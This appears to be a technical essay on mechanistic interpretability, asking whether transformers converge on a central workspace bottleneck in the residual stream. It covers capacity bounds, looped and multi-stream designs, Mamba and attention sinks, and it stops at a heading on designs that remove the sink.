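# Do transformers converge on a central information bottleneck?

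## Residual streams, bottlenecks and what convergence would mean

A transformer is a neural network that takes in text and predicts how it continues. ChatGPT, Claude and most other current AI assistants run on transformers. Their developers choose the network's layout and training procedure, but have to find out afterwards what happens inside the finished model. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work this out. In 2026, researchers in the field reported a similar arrangement in several models, in which many parts of the network share a small set of internal signals. These signals are located mainly in the middle layers and seem to matter most when a task takes some reasoning.

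Convergence would mean that separately trained models from different companies keep developing this arrangement without anyone designing it in. Tools for reading or correcting one model might then carry over to others. Otherwise, safety researchers may have to start afresh with each model.

### From tokens to a prediction

The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The splits can look arbitrary. Huang and Wang (2026) point out in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* that Qwen3-VL treats "bicycle" as a single token when a space comes before it and otherwise splits it into "b" and "icycle". The model then gives each token a vector, a list of numbers that may have a few hundred entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one.

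These vectors pass through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96). Each layer has an attention block and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. Neither block replaces the vector it receives. Each computes an update and adds it on, and the running total at each token position is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one layer as

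$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream that enters layer $\ell$ and $h'_\ell$ is the stream once attention has added its part. Apply the formula layer after layer and the stream at any depth comes out as the original token vectors plus everything the earlier blocks have added.

Attention moves information between positions. An attention block has several heads that run in parallel, and each head computes three shorter vectors at every position: a query, a key and a value. The head compares each position's query with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and turns the match scores into weights that sum to one. It then averages the values using those weights and adds a projection of the result to the stream at the query's position. An MLP acts on each position separately. It expands the vector into a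 larger space, applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back down. Barez and colleagues credit MLPs with much of the work of transforming features and retrieving facts.

*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, an outside assessment that Anthropic requested of its July 2026 work on Claude, gives an example of attention and MLPs working together. In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", attention moves the information "previous token is Michael" to the position of "Jordan". MLPs at that position then use the full name as a key and add what the model has stored about him, including basketball and Chicago. This happens before the sentence mentions sport, and the review concludes that the model looks up everything it may need and fetches the relevant part later.

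Most current models are pre-norm, meaning that each block rescales a copy of the stream to a standard size before reading it and leaves the stream itself unscaled. Barez and colleagues omit this step from their formula because, for a given input, it is close to a fixed linear adjustment and one overall scaling factor. This simplification is fair for most purposes, but less so where a few coordinates grow very large, because rescaling then shrinks all the others.

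After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities. One run through the layers is called a forward pass. It produces one new token, which is added to the text before the next pass.

### A crowded channel

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Layer 3's output can reach layer 30 only through the stream. Information stays there unless a later block cancels it by writing its negative. Because the stream has many dimensions, different blocks can use different parts of it. A single attention head often works with only 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads can write to directions that never interact.

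Space in the stream is still scarce, because an MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculated that halfway up a 50-layer model, the stream connects the neurons in the layers below to those in the layers above, and each group has 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. They called such vectors "bottleneck activations" and saw hints that some neurons and attention heads clear old information from the stream.

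So in one sense every transformer has a bottleneck by design. The dispute in 2026 is about a smaller part of the residual stream that researchers call a workspace, a limited set of representations that many processes write to and read from. The stream has thousands of dimensions, so it has room for a shared workspace, but it could equally carry thousands of separate signals that each connect only a few components.

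### A question that takes two steps

In an example on Neuronpedia, a public site for inspecting the insides of language models, the model Qwen correctly answered the question "How many legs has the animal that spins webs?" without first writing out any reasoning. Neither the question nor the answer names the animal. If Qwen gets to "eight" by way of "spider", then "spider" is an intermediate result inside one forward pass. Some layers have to produce it, and the residual stream has to carry it to the later layers that use it.

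*J-Space* (2026), an explainer published on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, traces the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has" through the 34 layers of Google's small Gemma 3 4B. It uses the Jacobian lens, which translates an internal vector into a ranked list of the words it tends to make the model produce, either immediately or later. "Spiders" first appears on the list at layer 21 and tops it from layer 22 to 24. At layer 25, the list shifts to body parts such as "legs" and "claws".

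A readable word is weak evidence by itself, since it might be a by-product that no later layer uses. Changing the word is a stronger test. *J-Space* reports that when Anthropic's researchers replaced the "spider" component in Claude Sonnet 4.5 with "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

A successful swap doesn't prove that the swapped concept was an intermediate step. Given "the capital city of the country that makes champagne", a model might compute France from champagne and then Paris from France. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* suggests that it might instead compute a general Frenchness and the need for a capital in parallel, then add the two. Swapping France would then still shift the answer, even though France was not a step towards it. One test is to compare swapping the intermediate with swapping the final answer, which should work about equally well if both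 draw on the same Frenchness. In the middle layers of Claude, swapping the intermediate worked much better. On some prompts in the reviewer's rerun with Qwen 3.6 27B, the two worked equally well, so at least some questions that look like two steps to a person may be one step for a given model.

### Where the idea of a workspace comes from

The cognitive scientist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in 1988 as an account of consciousness. In this theory, the brain consists largely of specialized processors, such as those for faces or grammar, which run in parallel and outside awareness. A shared workspace of limited capacity takes in a little of their output at a time and broadcasts it to all of them, making it available for report, memory and deliberate thought. Stanislas Dehaene, Jean-Pierre Changeux and others later tied the workspace to neurons with long-range connections, which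 Mashour, Roelfsema and colleagues (2020), in *Conscious Processing and the Global Neuronal Workspace Hypothesis*, liken to a distributed router. Baars, Franklin and Ramsoy (2013), in *Global Workspace Dynamics*, put the capacity at one to four unrelated items and suggested that global access may require this limit because simultaneous broadcasts would interfere with each other. The theory is contested as an account of the brain. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) tested its predictions on 256 people, and the results challenged several of its key tenets. A language model could still be organized as Baars described, even if brains are not and even if that organization has nothing to do with experience.

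### Four conditions

A channel is a "centralized bottleneck" if it meets four conditions: many components write to it and read from it, it can hold only a limited amount at once, flexible reasoning depends on it, and routine processing depends on it much less. The residual stream as a whole meets the first three, since every block reads and writes it, its dimensions are finite, and reasoning would collapse without it. But everything else the model does would collapse too, so the residual stream fails the fourth condition, which a workspace must also meet.

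An experimenter can test for breadth by changing one item in the channel and checking whether unrelated operations all follow. *J-Space* reports that swapping France for China in Claude changed the answers to questions about the capital, language and continent to Beijing, Chinese and Asia. Across the full set of such tests, swaps produced the matching answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength, which shows that different operations do reuse the same item, though far from reliably.

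*Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) reports that word-linked signals account for less than 10% of the variance in any layer of Claude. This doesn't show that their capacity is small, since a faint signal can carry many items. Counting the items is a better measure, but the count depends on the unit. About 25 word-directions are active at a time, but several words often belong to one idea, and later analyses that Dehaene and Naccache cite suggest about six coherent ideas in all. The most direct sign of a limit is interference, because adding a second task should reduce performance if the channel is nearly full. Claude's performance dropped only moderately when it had to hold a concept in mind during arithmetic.

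In *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, He and Wu (2026) show that removing the channel (an ablation) and checking whether reasoning fails can establish little about whether reasoning depends on it. They built a small language model (6.9 million parameters) whose modules can communicate only through a learned workspace. One module has information about who holds each object, and another about where each person is. Answering "Where is the football?" requires both. Ablating the workspace lowered accuracy by 69 to 78 percentage points on such questions and by at most 2.3 points on questions that need only one module.

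That result fits two different computations. The first module may send the holder's name, which the second looks up in its own memory. Or the message may already contain the place, and the second module passes it on. To tell these apart, He and Wu transplanted a message from another input. In the model's own input, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital without it. In the input that supplies the transplanted message, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. A second module that ignores the transplanted message will output "room", one that relays a finished answer will output "kitchen", and only one that looks up "Bill" in its own memory will output "hospital". The main models gave the "hospital" type of answer in 97% of cases, compared with 0.4% without the transplant.

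Ablation can also understate how much a model uses a channel. When He and Wu gave the modules a second route, ablating the workspace did almost no harm, although the transplant still showed that the model was using it. Ordinary transformers have many such routes, so a modest drop in performance after ablation is poor evidence that a channel is unused.

For routine processing, the clearest demonstration so far involves a Spanish passage. Dehaene and Naccache report that after "French" replaced "Spanish" in Claude's word-linked signals, the model answered French when asked what language the passage was in, but kept writing in Spanish. Testing for this selectivity requires a careful control, because almost any damage to a network may impair its answers to multi-step questions before it impairs its grammar. Researchers have to show that removing the workspace hurts reasoning more than removing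 a randomly chosen part of the stream of the same size does.

### Forced, usual or occasional

If a model meets all four conditions, three claims of very different strength could follow. Writers do not always distinguish them.

The most ambitious claim is that the architecture forces such a channel on anything with a residual stream, attention and MLPs. A single capable transformer without a workspace would refute this. Untrained networks with random weights are a useful control. They cannot reason, so they cannot meet all the conditions, but if a supposed signature of the workspace already appears in them, it comes from the design or the measuring tool, not from learning. If the design causes the channel, then altering the relevant part and training again on the same data should make the channel weaken or vanish.

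He and Wu's experiments give a reason to doubt the strong claim, because they show that a design can include a channel without determining how the trained model uses it. One of their workspace models barely used its broadcast. Two others differed only in their training data, but one relayed finished answers while the other recombined information. These networks are tiny and purpose-built, so the results don't show how often large models do either.

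A weaker claim is that training usually produces a workspace, because sharing intermediate results is a good way to solve the problems that come up in text. Dehaene and Naccache take this view of Claude. They say it develops a workspace separate from its specialized modules, even though its initial design has no such division and its training doesn't explicitly require one. Their evidence comes from one company's models. Testing how often a workspace forms would require many models of different sizes, from different makers, trained on different data, including a count of those that don't develop one. It would also require snapshots from different stages of training, to show when the workspace forms and whether flexible reasoning improves along with it.

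Huang and Wang offer a small example of such evidence, from models that process images as well as text. Across several model families and sizes, they found similar patterns in which concepts were readable and in how the question changed them, although the models' internal organization differed. In a model they trained themselves, concepts became readable early, but the model reliably selected the ones a question called for only later. A model can evidently have readable concepts without a working workspace, so a survey that checks only for readable concepts will overcount workspaces.

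The weakest claim is that some models happen to have a workspace. Thoroughly examining one model can be enough to establish this, but the claim gives no basis for predicting whether another model has one.

Whether we can say that transformers "usually" converge or only "sometimes" do depends largely on how independent the models are. Developers train on overlapping collections of web text, copy one another's designs and in some cases train on the outputs of one another's models. Ten models that agree may therefore amount to far fewer than ten independent trials, and the most informative cases are models that differ in both data and design.

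## What the transformer design forces and what it only permits

At any one token position, an intermediate result such as "spider" can reach a later layer only through the residual stream. This design constraint is the best argument for the strong claim that every capable transformer must develop a central channel.

The argument gets weaker once there is more than one position. A 1,000-token prompt has 1,000 residual streams, and attention lets each one draw on all those before it, so a model can leave a result where it computed it and fetch it later. *MicroLens* (2026) shows such a "handoff" in an open model, where attention at particular layers moves what the model has stored about a subject to the last token. Some signals also seem to be present at several positions at once. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* found that when Qwen 3.6 27B reads an ambiguous sentence, its internal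 signals often include Chinese tokens for "what does this mean". Pushing against those signals made the model miss puns and rhymes, but doing so at any single position did not have this effect.

The transformer design gives each token its own channel and has no central hub. A workspace could still exist as a common code, with every position using the same directions for the same concepts, but the design doesn't require one.

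### How much one stream can hold

Suppose a model has to track the order of 16 objects while someone swaps them around. There are 16! possible orders, about 21 trillion, so specifying one takes log₂(16!) ≈ 44.3 bits. A stream with 4,096 coordinates of 16 bits each has 65,536 raw bits, enough for almost 1,500 such orders.

No model gets near that figure, because the blocks mostly read directions rather than individual bits, and directions interfere. Two random directions in a space of $d$ dimensions overlap by about $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 1.6% for 4,096 dimensions. If $k$ other items are active at the same strength, reading one item also picks up noise of about $\sqrt{k/d}$ of its size, or 8% for 25 items and 49% for 1,000. Directions for related concepts overlap far more than random ones. In Ouro, a 2.6-billion-parameter model, Wang and Reid (*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*,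 2026) found an average cosine of 0.36 between the directions for different countries and 0.67 between those for months, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. A stream may therefore have room for many unrelated items but only a few similar ones.

Attention may be a tighter limit than storage, since a result at one position is no use to another unless a head can retrieve it. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, put a bound on the number of states $|S|$ that a single attention layer can tell apart:

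$$\log_2 |S| = O\!\left(H \cdot \log_2 L \cdot \sqrt{d_h}\right)$$

Here $H$ is the number of heads, $L$ the context length and $d_h$ the number of dimensions per head. A head needs $\log_2 L$ bits to single out one of $L$ positions. The square root stands for the number of value directions that remain distinguishable after the head averages over positions. GPT-3 has 96 heads of 128 dimensions each. With a context of roughly 128,000 tokens, the formula gives about 18,425 bits if the unknown constant is 1. That is less than a tenth of the raw bits in GPT-3's stream, but about 400 times what the 16 objects need.

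The bound holds only if the values at different positions are nearly uncorrelated and the heads carry roughly independent information. Guo and colleagues also assume the square root instead of deriving it. They can't check it against their data, because the four open models they use to study scaling all have heads of 128 dimensions. The bound also covers only one layer's attention, so a whole network may exceed it.

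Guo and colleagues conclude that total capacity is not what limits models. They suspect that attention delivers less of the relevant information at each step as a written chain of reasoning grows. On puzzles about rearranging objects, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78% at 10 moves to 34% at 30, and the twelve models they tested fell below half somewhere between 19 and 31 moves. In open models, attention spread over more tokens as the reasoning went on, and wider spread went with more errors (correlations of −0.68 to −0.74). I would not put much weight on this spreading as an explanation, because spread and errors both rise with the length of the puzzle anyway, and Guo and colleagues estimate that the measured spreading accounts for only about 11% of the growth in errors that their model requires.

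The gap between these figures and the measured contents matters most for the workspace question. Wang and Reid report that Anthropic's original study found the workspace holds about 25 words at a time. Even at 17 bits a word, enough to pick one word from a vocabulary of about 130,000, that is only 425 bits. Neither the width of the stream nor the bound on attention forces a limit that tight, so either training made the workspace that small or the measuring tool picks up only part of it.

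### How many steps fit in one pass

In *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Tasks*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) worked out how far a model can follow a chain of facts without writing out intermediate steps. The model is given a list of pairs such as "a b", "b c" and "c d", possibly out of order, followed by a starting item, and has to name the item a given number of steps along the chain.

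In the first layer, the second item of each pair picks up the first, so its position now holds a one-step fragment. From then on, whenever two positions have an item in common, the later one copies what the earlier one holds. "a to b" and "b to c" merge into "a to c", then these longer fragments merge in turn, and the reach roughly doubles with every layer. It can triple when a position finds a matching fragment on each side of its own. With $L$ attention layers, the largest number of steps $S$ therefore lies in the range

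$$2^{L-1} - 1 \;\le\; S \;\le\; \frac{3^{L-1}-1}{2}$$

This means three layers can handle three steps in any order, and four if the order is favorable. A three-layer model trained by Tian and colleagues solved three-step problems perfectly. It got about 90% of four-step problems right when the third fact came after the second and fourth, and about 20% otherwise. It got 25% of five-step problems right.

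The same formula predicts at least 511 steps for a ten-layer model, which is not realistic. The proof assumes that each vector is large enough for everything it collects, and by the tenth layer the last position would hold between 512 and 19,683 items in separate subspaces. A stream of 4,096 dimensions doesn't have 19,683 separate subspaces. Depth and capacity therefore trade off, because doing many steps in few layers requires storing a lot at once.

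This scheme has no center. All positions assemble their own fragments at the same time, and where an intermediate result ends up depends on the order of the facts in the prompt. The transformer design thus permits multi-step reasoning without anything like a global workspace.

A longer input makes the computation in one forward pass wider but no deeper, because information can move up at most one layer at a time. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) argues that, for some tasks, this caps the accuracy of any model that doesn't write out its reasoning, regardless of how it was trained. One such task is multiplying a long sequence of elements from A₅, the group of 60 even rearrangements of five objects. The paper puts the cap for long sequences at 1 in 60, the accuracy of random guessing. He and colleagues trained small transformers, most with four layers, to write down the running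 product, and these solved every length tested, up to 128 elements. When the researchers erased the written steps, accuracy fell to chance. Models that had never learned to write steps handled only short sequences, though deeper models handled longer ones than shallower models did.

The two results are compatible. An extra layer may double the number of steps a model can handle, but a trained model has a fixed number of layers, and a long enough problem will need more than it has. Neither result bears much on the spider question, which takes only two steps.

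The design does force one narrow channel. A conclusion that forms in a late layer can't reach the early layers at the next position except through the token the model writes. With a vocabulary of 130,000, a token carries at most 17 bits. All serial reasoning beyond a single pass has to go through this channel. When He and colleagues erased the written reasoning of open models on the mathematics tests MATH-500 and AIME, accuracy dropped by 52 to 82 percentage points. But this channel consists of text, which anyone can read, and the dispute is about what happens before the model outputs the token.

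### Why circuits might agree on a direction

*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* explains why transformers might develop a common code even though their design doesn't require one. Many circuits can produce the concept "basketball", such as from any player's name, and many can use it, whether to name the sport or to describe a stadium. If each circuit that writes the concept used its own direction, every circuit that reads it would have to recognize all of those directions. With 50 writers and 50 readers, training would have to get 2,500 pairings right. A common direction needs only 100 connections, one per circuit. The review compares this to well-organized software, whose modules communicate through a fixed interface.

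The circuits could use any direction for a concept, as long as they agree on it. The reviewer suggests that training may favor one near the output direction, which the unembedding uses to score the word. Training changes a model in many small steps, and each step involves only the circuits that are active on the current text, so it pushes the concept in a somewhat arbitrary direction. But a concept in use often appears later as a word in the text, which gives many of these pushes a small component in common. This common part grows in proportion to the number of pushes, while the arbitrary parts mostly cancel, so their sum grows only with the square root of that number. If the common part is 5% of a typical push and the rest is random, the common part becomes the larger of the two after about 400 pushes.

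This is a hypothesis about training, and the reviewer adds an exception. When one particular circuit produces a concept and only one other reads it, the two can use a private direction and gain nothing from a public one. In Tian and colleagues' theory, attention in one layer multiplies an item by a matrix before storing it, and attention in a later layer finds the item because its own matrix undoes the first. This is enough for several steps of reasoning, and no other part of the network needs to decode the item.

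The coordination argument explains why many circuits would share directions for popular concepts, which is the first of the four conditions for a centralized bottleneck. It doesn't explain why the shared code would hold only a few concepts at once, or why routine processing would bypass it. A model with 10,000 popular concepts, all available at the same time, would fit the argument and have no bottleneck.

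A direct test would check whether widely used concepts lie closer to their output directions than privately used ones do. Wang and Reid measured something less direct. They applied the unembedding to vectors partway through three models and counted how often the top word was the one the model went on to produce. In the middle layers of Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary transformer, the words matched at most 9% of the time. Ouro runs its 48 layers four times, and its training scored the output after each loop. Its words matched 64 to 71% of the time at the ends of the loops and 1 to 7% in between. Huginn repeats a block of four layers, and the number of repeats varied during training, so the unembedding was applied to vectors from every depth. Its words matched 15 to 25% of the time throughout.

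This fits the idea that pressure from the output pulls internal vectors towards output directions. It also suggests that the pull is weak in the middle of an ordinary model, although a test based on the next word can miss concepts that the model uses later.

### Models with other layouts

If the standard layout produces the workspace, then changing the layout should change the workspace. Several recent designs allow a rough check.

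DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model with 284 billion parameters, has four residual streams per token instead of one. Each block reads a weighted mixture of the four and writes its update back with a second set of weights, while a third set mixes the streams with each other:

$$X_{\ell+1} = H^{\mathrm{res}} X_\ell + (H^{\mathrm{post}})^{\top} F(H^{\mathrm{pre}} X_\ell)$$

where $X_\ell$ contains all four streams and $F$ is the attention or MLP block. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, found that a typical block effectively uses about two of the four. One pair of streams dominates in the first half of the network and the other pair in the second half, where the streams barely mix. Switching off the mixing in the second half raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by only 1.9%. In the first half, it raised perplexity by 41%. Earlier research that Zhao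 and colleagues cite found a different arrangement in much smaller models with a closely related design, where a single stream did most of the work.

Streams that look alike may also differ in importance. *Ablate and Rescue* (Peng, Rai and colleagues, 2026) removed two streams at a time from a four-stream model with 781 million parameters, then restored one of them. With streams 0 and 1 removed, restoring stream 0 undid 84% of the damage on average, while restoring stream 1 undid 59%. Developers can also make streams specialize, as in *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026), which assigns different training objectives to different streams. In *Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections for Parameter-Efficient Finetuning* (2026), some layers mixed all the streams and others almost none.

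How a multi-stream model uses its streams therefore seems to depend a good deal on training. No one appears to have tested a multi-stream model for a workspace yet, so it is unknown whether any of these models has one. Zhao and colleagues and Peng and colleagues measured changes in predictions and average benchmark scores, which can't separate flexible reasoning from routine processing.

Wang and Reid ran such tests on looped models. Their eleven types of experiment covered Ouro, Huginn and Qwen3.6-27B, and used the Jacobian lens to read and edit concepts. Swapping one concept for another, such as France for China, produced the matching answer in 42% of trials on Qwen and 38% on Ouro, but on Ouro they had to repeat the edit in every remaining loop. Editing a single loop worked in only 21 to 29% of trials. After an early edit, later loops tended to recompute the original answer from the prompt.

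Huginn keeps a concept readable through all sixteen repeats because it receives the encoded prompt afresh at each one, not because it stores the concept. When Wang and Reid stopped this input halfway through, the correct answer dropped from a median rank of 11 in the lens's word list to 2,749 within one repeat, and soon to about 40,000, which is no better than chance. A workspace-like arrangement can evidently form in both designs, but the layout and training affect where it is and how long its contents last.

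Wang and Reid also tested a version of Ouro with further training on reasoning examples. Most results barely changed, but one sign of selectivity disappeared. In the original model, the language of a passage was somewhat easier to read from the internal signals when the task required it. In the retrained version, whether the task required it made no difference. Since the two versions have the same architecture, the architecture alone can't account for that property.

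Mamba models depart further from the transformer. They have no attention, and each layer instead keeps a recurrent state, which it updates at every token:

$$s_t = A_t\, s_{t-1} + B_t\, x_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the layer's input at token $t$, and $A_t$ and $B_t$ control how much of the old state to keep and what to add. Everything a layer retains from earlier tokens has to fit into this fixed-size state, so Mamba's design forces a bottleneck between past and present that a transformer doesn't have.

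Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, looked for intermediate concepts in both the residual stream and the recurrent state. They asked Mamba-2 a question about the U.S. state where the Space Needle is located and tracked "Seattle", which the prompt never mentions. In the recurrent state of one layer, Seattle stayed at the top of the ranking from the word "Needle" to the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, it fell out of the top 100 in every layer while the model processed "its northern border", then returned to first place at the last token. In each of the four Mamba models tested, combining the two readings recovered more intermediate concepts than the residual stream alone on at least five of six task types.

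Readable concepts were much easier to find than usable ones. The table shows how often each model answered two-step questions correctly, and how often swapping the intermediate concept changed the answer to match. The first three rows come from the looped-model study, which used a somewhat different editing formula.

| Model | Design | Correct before the edit | New answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
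| Qwen3.6-27B | transformer | 63% | 52% |
| Ouro 2.6B | looped transformer | 48% | 29% |
| Huginn 3.5B | looped transformer | 28% | 6% |
| Pythia 2.8B | transformer | 21% | 6% |
| Mamba-1 2.8B | recurrent state | 22% | 7% |
| Mamba-2 2.7B | recurrent state | 28% | 8% |
| Mamba-3 1.5B | recurrent state | 30% | 7% |
| Nemotron-3.5 30B | recurrent state and attention | 54% | 17% |

Success after the edit correlates more closely with a model's accuracy before the edit than with its architecture. Models that rarely answered correctly before the edit rarely gave the new answer after it, with or without attention. Nemotron does worse than its earlier accuracy would suggest, but its attention layers keep a separate record of earlier tokens, which the edits did not change.

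The closest to a controlled comparison is between Pythia, Mamba-1 and Mamba-2, which are about the same size and were trained on the same public text collection, the Pile. The swap worked in 5 of 90 trials on Pythia, 6 on Mamba-1 and 7 on Mamba-2. All three models failed more than two thirds of the questions before any edit, so this comparison was very unlikely to reveal an effect of the design.

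## Attention sinks

In nearly every transformer researchers have examined, many attention heads focus on the same token, called an attention sink. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025) found that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B puts almost 80% of its attention in a typical prompt on the first token, which is usually a meaningless start-of-text marker. The sink looks like a candidate for a central channel because so many heads read from it. It is also a good test case for claims about convergence, because several teams have retrained models with a single part of the design changed.

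### Why softmax creates sinks

The function that turns an attention head's match scores $s_j$ into weights is called softmax:

$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

The weights are all positive and sum to one, so a head can't directly ignore every token. Suppose a head responds to apostrophes, but none of the five tokens it can attend to is an apostrophe. If all five scores are 0, each token gets a weight of 0.2, and the head adds the average of five irrelevant values to the residual stream. If the first token has a score of 6 instead, its weight is 403/407, or 99%. The head then adds almost nothing, as long as the first token's value vector is close to zero.

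This default is easy to override. An apostrophe with a score of 10 would get 98% of the weight. The default is harder to maintain in long texts. With 1,000 other tokens at a score of 0, a score of 6 gives the first token only 29% of the weight, and it would need a score of about 12 to get back to 99%.

Barbero and colleagues describe a real head of this kind in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B. It attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and to the start marker otherwise. In the prompt they show, the start marker has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest.

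*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that softmax models need an attention sink to solve one simple task. The model must output the average of the tokens so far when it reaches a special trigger token, and zero everywhere else. If a head spreads its attention over ordinary tokens before the trigger, it can output zero only by shrinking their values to almost nothing, but then it can't output their average at the trigger. So any single-layer softmax model that solves the task almost perfectly must put nearly all its attention on the first token at every position except the trigger. In a deeper model, at least one layer must do so at some position. A model with ReLU attention can solve the task without a sink because its attention weights can all be zero.

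The theorems cover stacks of plain attention layers without MLPs. They show that one kind of behavior requires a sink, but they do not establish how much of that behavior real models need.

### Which models have sinks, and from when

In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) counted an attention head as a sink head if it gave the first token more than 30% of its attention on average. By this measure, 77% of the heads in GPT2-XL were sink heads, 92% in LLaMA2-7B, 97% in Mistral-7B and 99% in LLaMA3-8B. They also found sinks in the OPT and Pythia families, including a Pythia model with only 14 million parameters. In *Before Attention Sinks Form*, Yang and Song (2026) report sinks in more recent models, such as Qwen3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS.

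The content of the text hardly affects whether a sink forms. When Gu and colleagues fed the models randomly chosen tokens, 70% of heads in GPT2-XL and 75 to 91% in the other three were still sink heads. The first-token sink disappeared only when the input was a single repeated token, and only in the LLaMA and Mistral models. These models encode relative positions, and Gu and colleagues proved that all copies of the repeated token then have identical vectors, so the attention disperses among them. GPT2-XL encodes absolute positions and kept its sink in 62% of heads.

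Whether sinks become more common as models get larger depends on the threshold used to count them. Gu and colleagues used a threshold of 30% and saw a clear trend only in the Pythia family. Barbero and colleagues used 80% and found that sinks made up 46% of the heads in Llama 3.1 8B, 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model. The looser threshold may hide the trend, since a model that already scores 99% can hardly score higher.

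The layer at which sinks begin varies more. In Llama-2-7B, attention to the first token jumps at around layer 2. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a fixed property of the architecture, but Yang and Song's results suggest that this doesn't always hold. They counted a sink as starting at the first layer where at least half the heads give the first token more than 30% of their attention. In Qwen3, that was layer 3 for 10 prompts and layer 7 for 40 others.

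Sinks are absent at the start of training. In a 60-million-parameter model that Gu and colleagues trained for 20,000 steps, they emerged between steps 1,000 and 2,000 and then strengthened. With too little training data, they never appeared. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in models with 7 billion parameters, sinks were present in 46% of heads after 100 billion training tokens and in 63% after 200 billion. The comparison with untrained networks therefore shows that models learn sinks, even if their design makes sinks easy to learn.

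### Why the first token

The first token is special because attention runs only backwards, so the first token can attend only to itself, while every other token can attend to it. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) reports first-token sinks even in two-layer attention networks trained on data in which no position had a special role. When the mask treats the first few tokens as a shared prefix, the sinks spread over the whole prefix.

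Li and colleagues traced how this asymmetry turns into a sink in Llama-2-7B. A later position receives a weighted average of many value vectors, and an average varies less than the values in it. An even average of ten independent values, for example, has about a third of the standard deviation of a single value. The first position can attend only to itself, so it keeps the full variation. This makes its vector an outlier, which activates a few unusually strong neurons in the next MLP. These neurons produce extremely large values, called massive activations, in a few coordinates of the residual stream. When the next block rescales the vector, these coordinates dominate it, so the first token has almost the same key in every prompt. In some heads, nearly all queries align with that key.

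To test this account, Li and colleagues stopped the token at position 10 from attending to anything before it, and the token became a new sink. It also became a sink when they amplified how far its attention output deviated from the average output, but not when they only made the output vector longer. Both interventions also produced sinks in Llama-3-8B. The account also fits the result for repeated tokens. Averaging identical vectors doesn't reduce their variation, so each copy resembles a first token.

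Training can still move the sink. Gu and colleagues put a fixed token in the second or third position of every training text, and the sink formed there instead of on the first token. Barbero and colleagues found that a model trained with a start marker always in first place came to depend on that marker. When they left it out, the share of sink heads fell from 91% to 0.05%, and loss, a measure of prediction error, rose from 2.69 to 7.56. A model trained without start markers formed sinks on whatever token came first.

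### What a model gains from a sink

The variance account explains where sinks form but not why training keeps them. Gu and colleagues suggest that the first token serves as a key bias, a fixed key that absorbs surplus attention and contributes almost nothing to the output. In LLaMA3-8B, the first token's key has a smaller norm than other keys, which on its own would lower its attention score. The score is still high because the key points in nearly the same direction as most queries.

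If that is the sink's purpose, a model should stop using the first token as a sink when surplus attention would do less harm elsewhere. Gu and colleagues trained a model in which each head had an extra learned key with a value of zero. Attention moved to the extra key in 73% of heads, no sink heads remained on the first token, and the loss barely changed (3.72 instead of 3.73). They then replaced the zero value with fixed vectors of increasing length. With the longest vector they tried in one direction, only 2% of heads still used the extra key as a sink, and 26% used the first token again.

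Barbero and colleagues see a larger benefit in sinks, which is that they would limit how much attention mixes positions. Too much mixing over many layers makes the positions' vectors hard to tell apart, and a head that attends to the sink leaves the stream nearly unchanged. Their analysis bounds how much a change to one token can affect another by summing over all the paths between them, with each path weighted by the product of the attention weights along it. Attention to the sink lowers the weights on all the other paths. When they changed "greatest" to "best" in a prompt for Gemma 7B, the effect spread much further without the start marker than with it.

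That experiment is hard to interpret because removing the marker from a model trained to rely on it may disrupt almost everything the model does, as the jump in loss to 7.56 in their smaller model suggests. Better evidence supports a second prediction, that the brake should matter more in long texts. Among models with about 120 million parameters, those trained on texts of 128 tokens had almost no sinks, while those trained on longer texts had many.

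Sun and colleagues propose that sinks have a different benefit, which is to help some heads focus on nearby words. They found that, apart from the sink itself, sink heads mostly attend to tokens close to the query. A head that doesn't use distant words can send its leftover attention to the first token instead of spreading it over the whole text. To test this, they trained 7-billion-parameter models whose loss counted only predictions far into the text. The share of sink heads was 46% when the loss counted positions 1 to 4,096, 13% when it left out the first 1,024 of these, and 6% when it counted positions 2,048 to 6,144, at almost the same perplexity.

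This result fits poorly with the idea that sinks limit mixing. Models that have to predict only at long range should need that limit most, yet they had the fewest sinks. Lengthening the maximum context from 256 to 4,096 tokens also made little difference (42% against 46%), although the effect that Barbero and colleagues found may level off before 256 tokens in a larger model. The best-supported explanation is that heads need a harmless default. A model could use that default to reduce mixing or to focus on nearby words, and different heads may well use it for different purposes.

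### Designs that remove the sink

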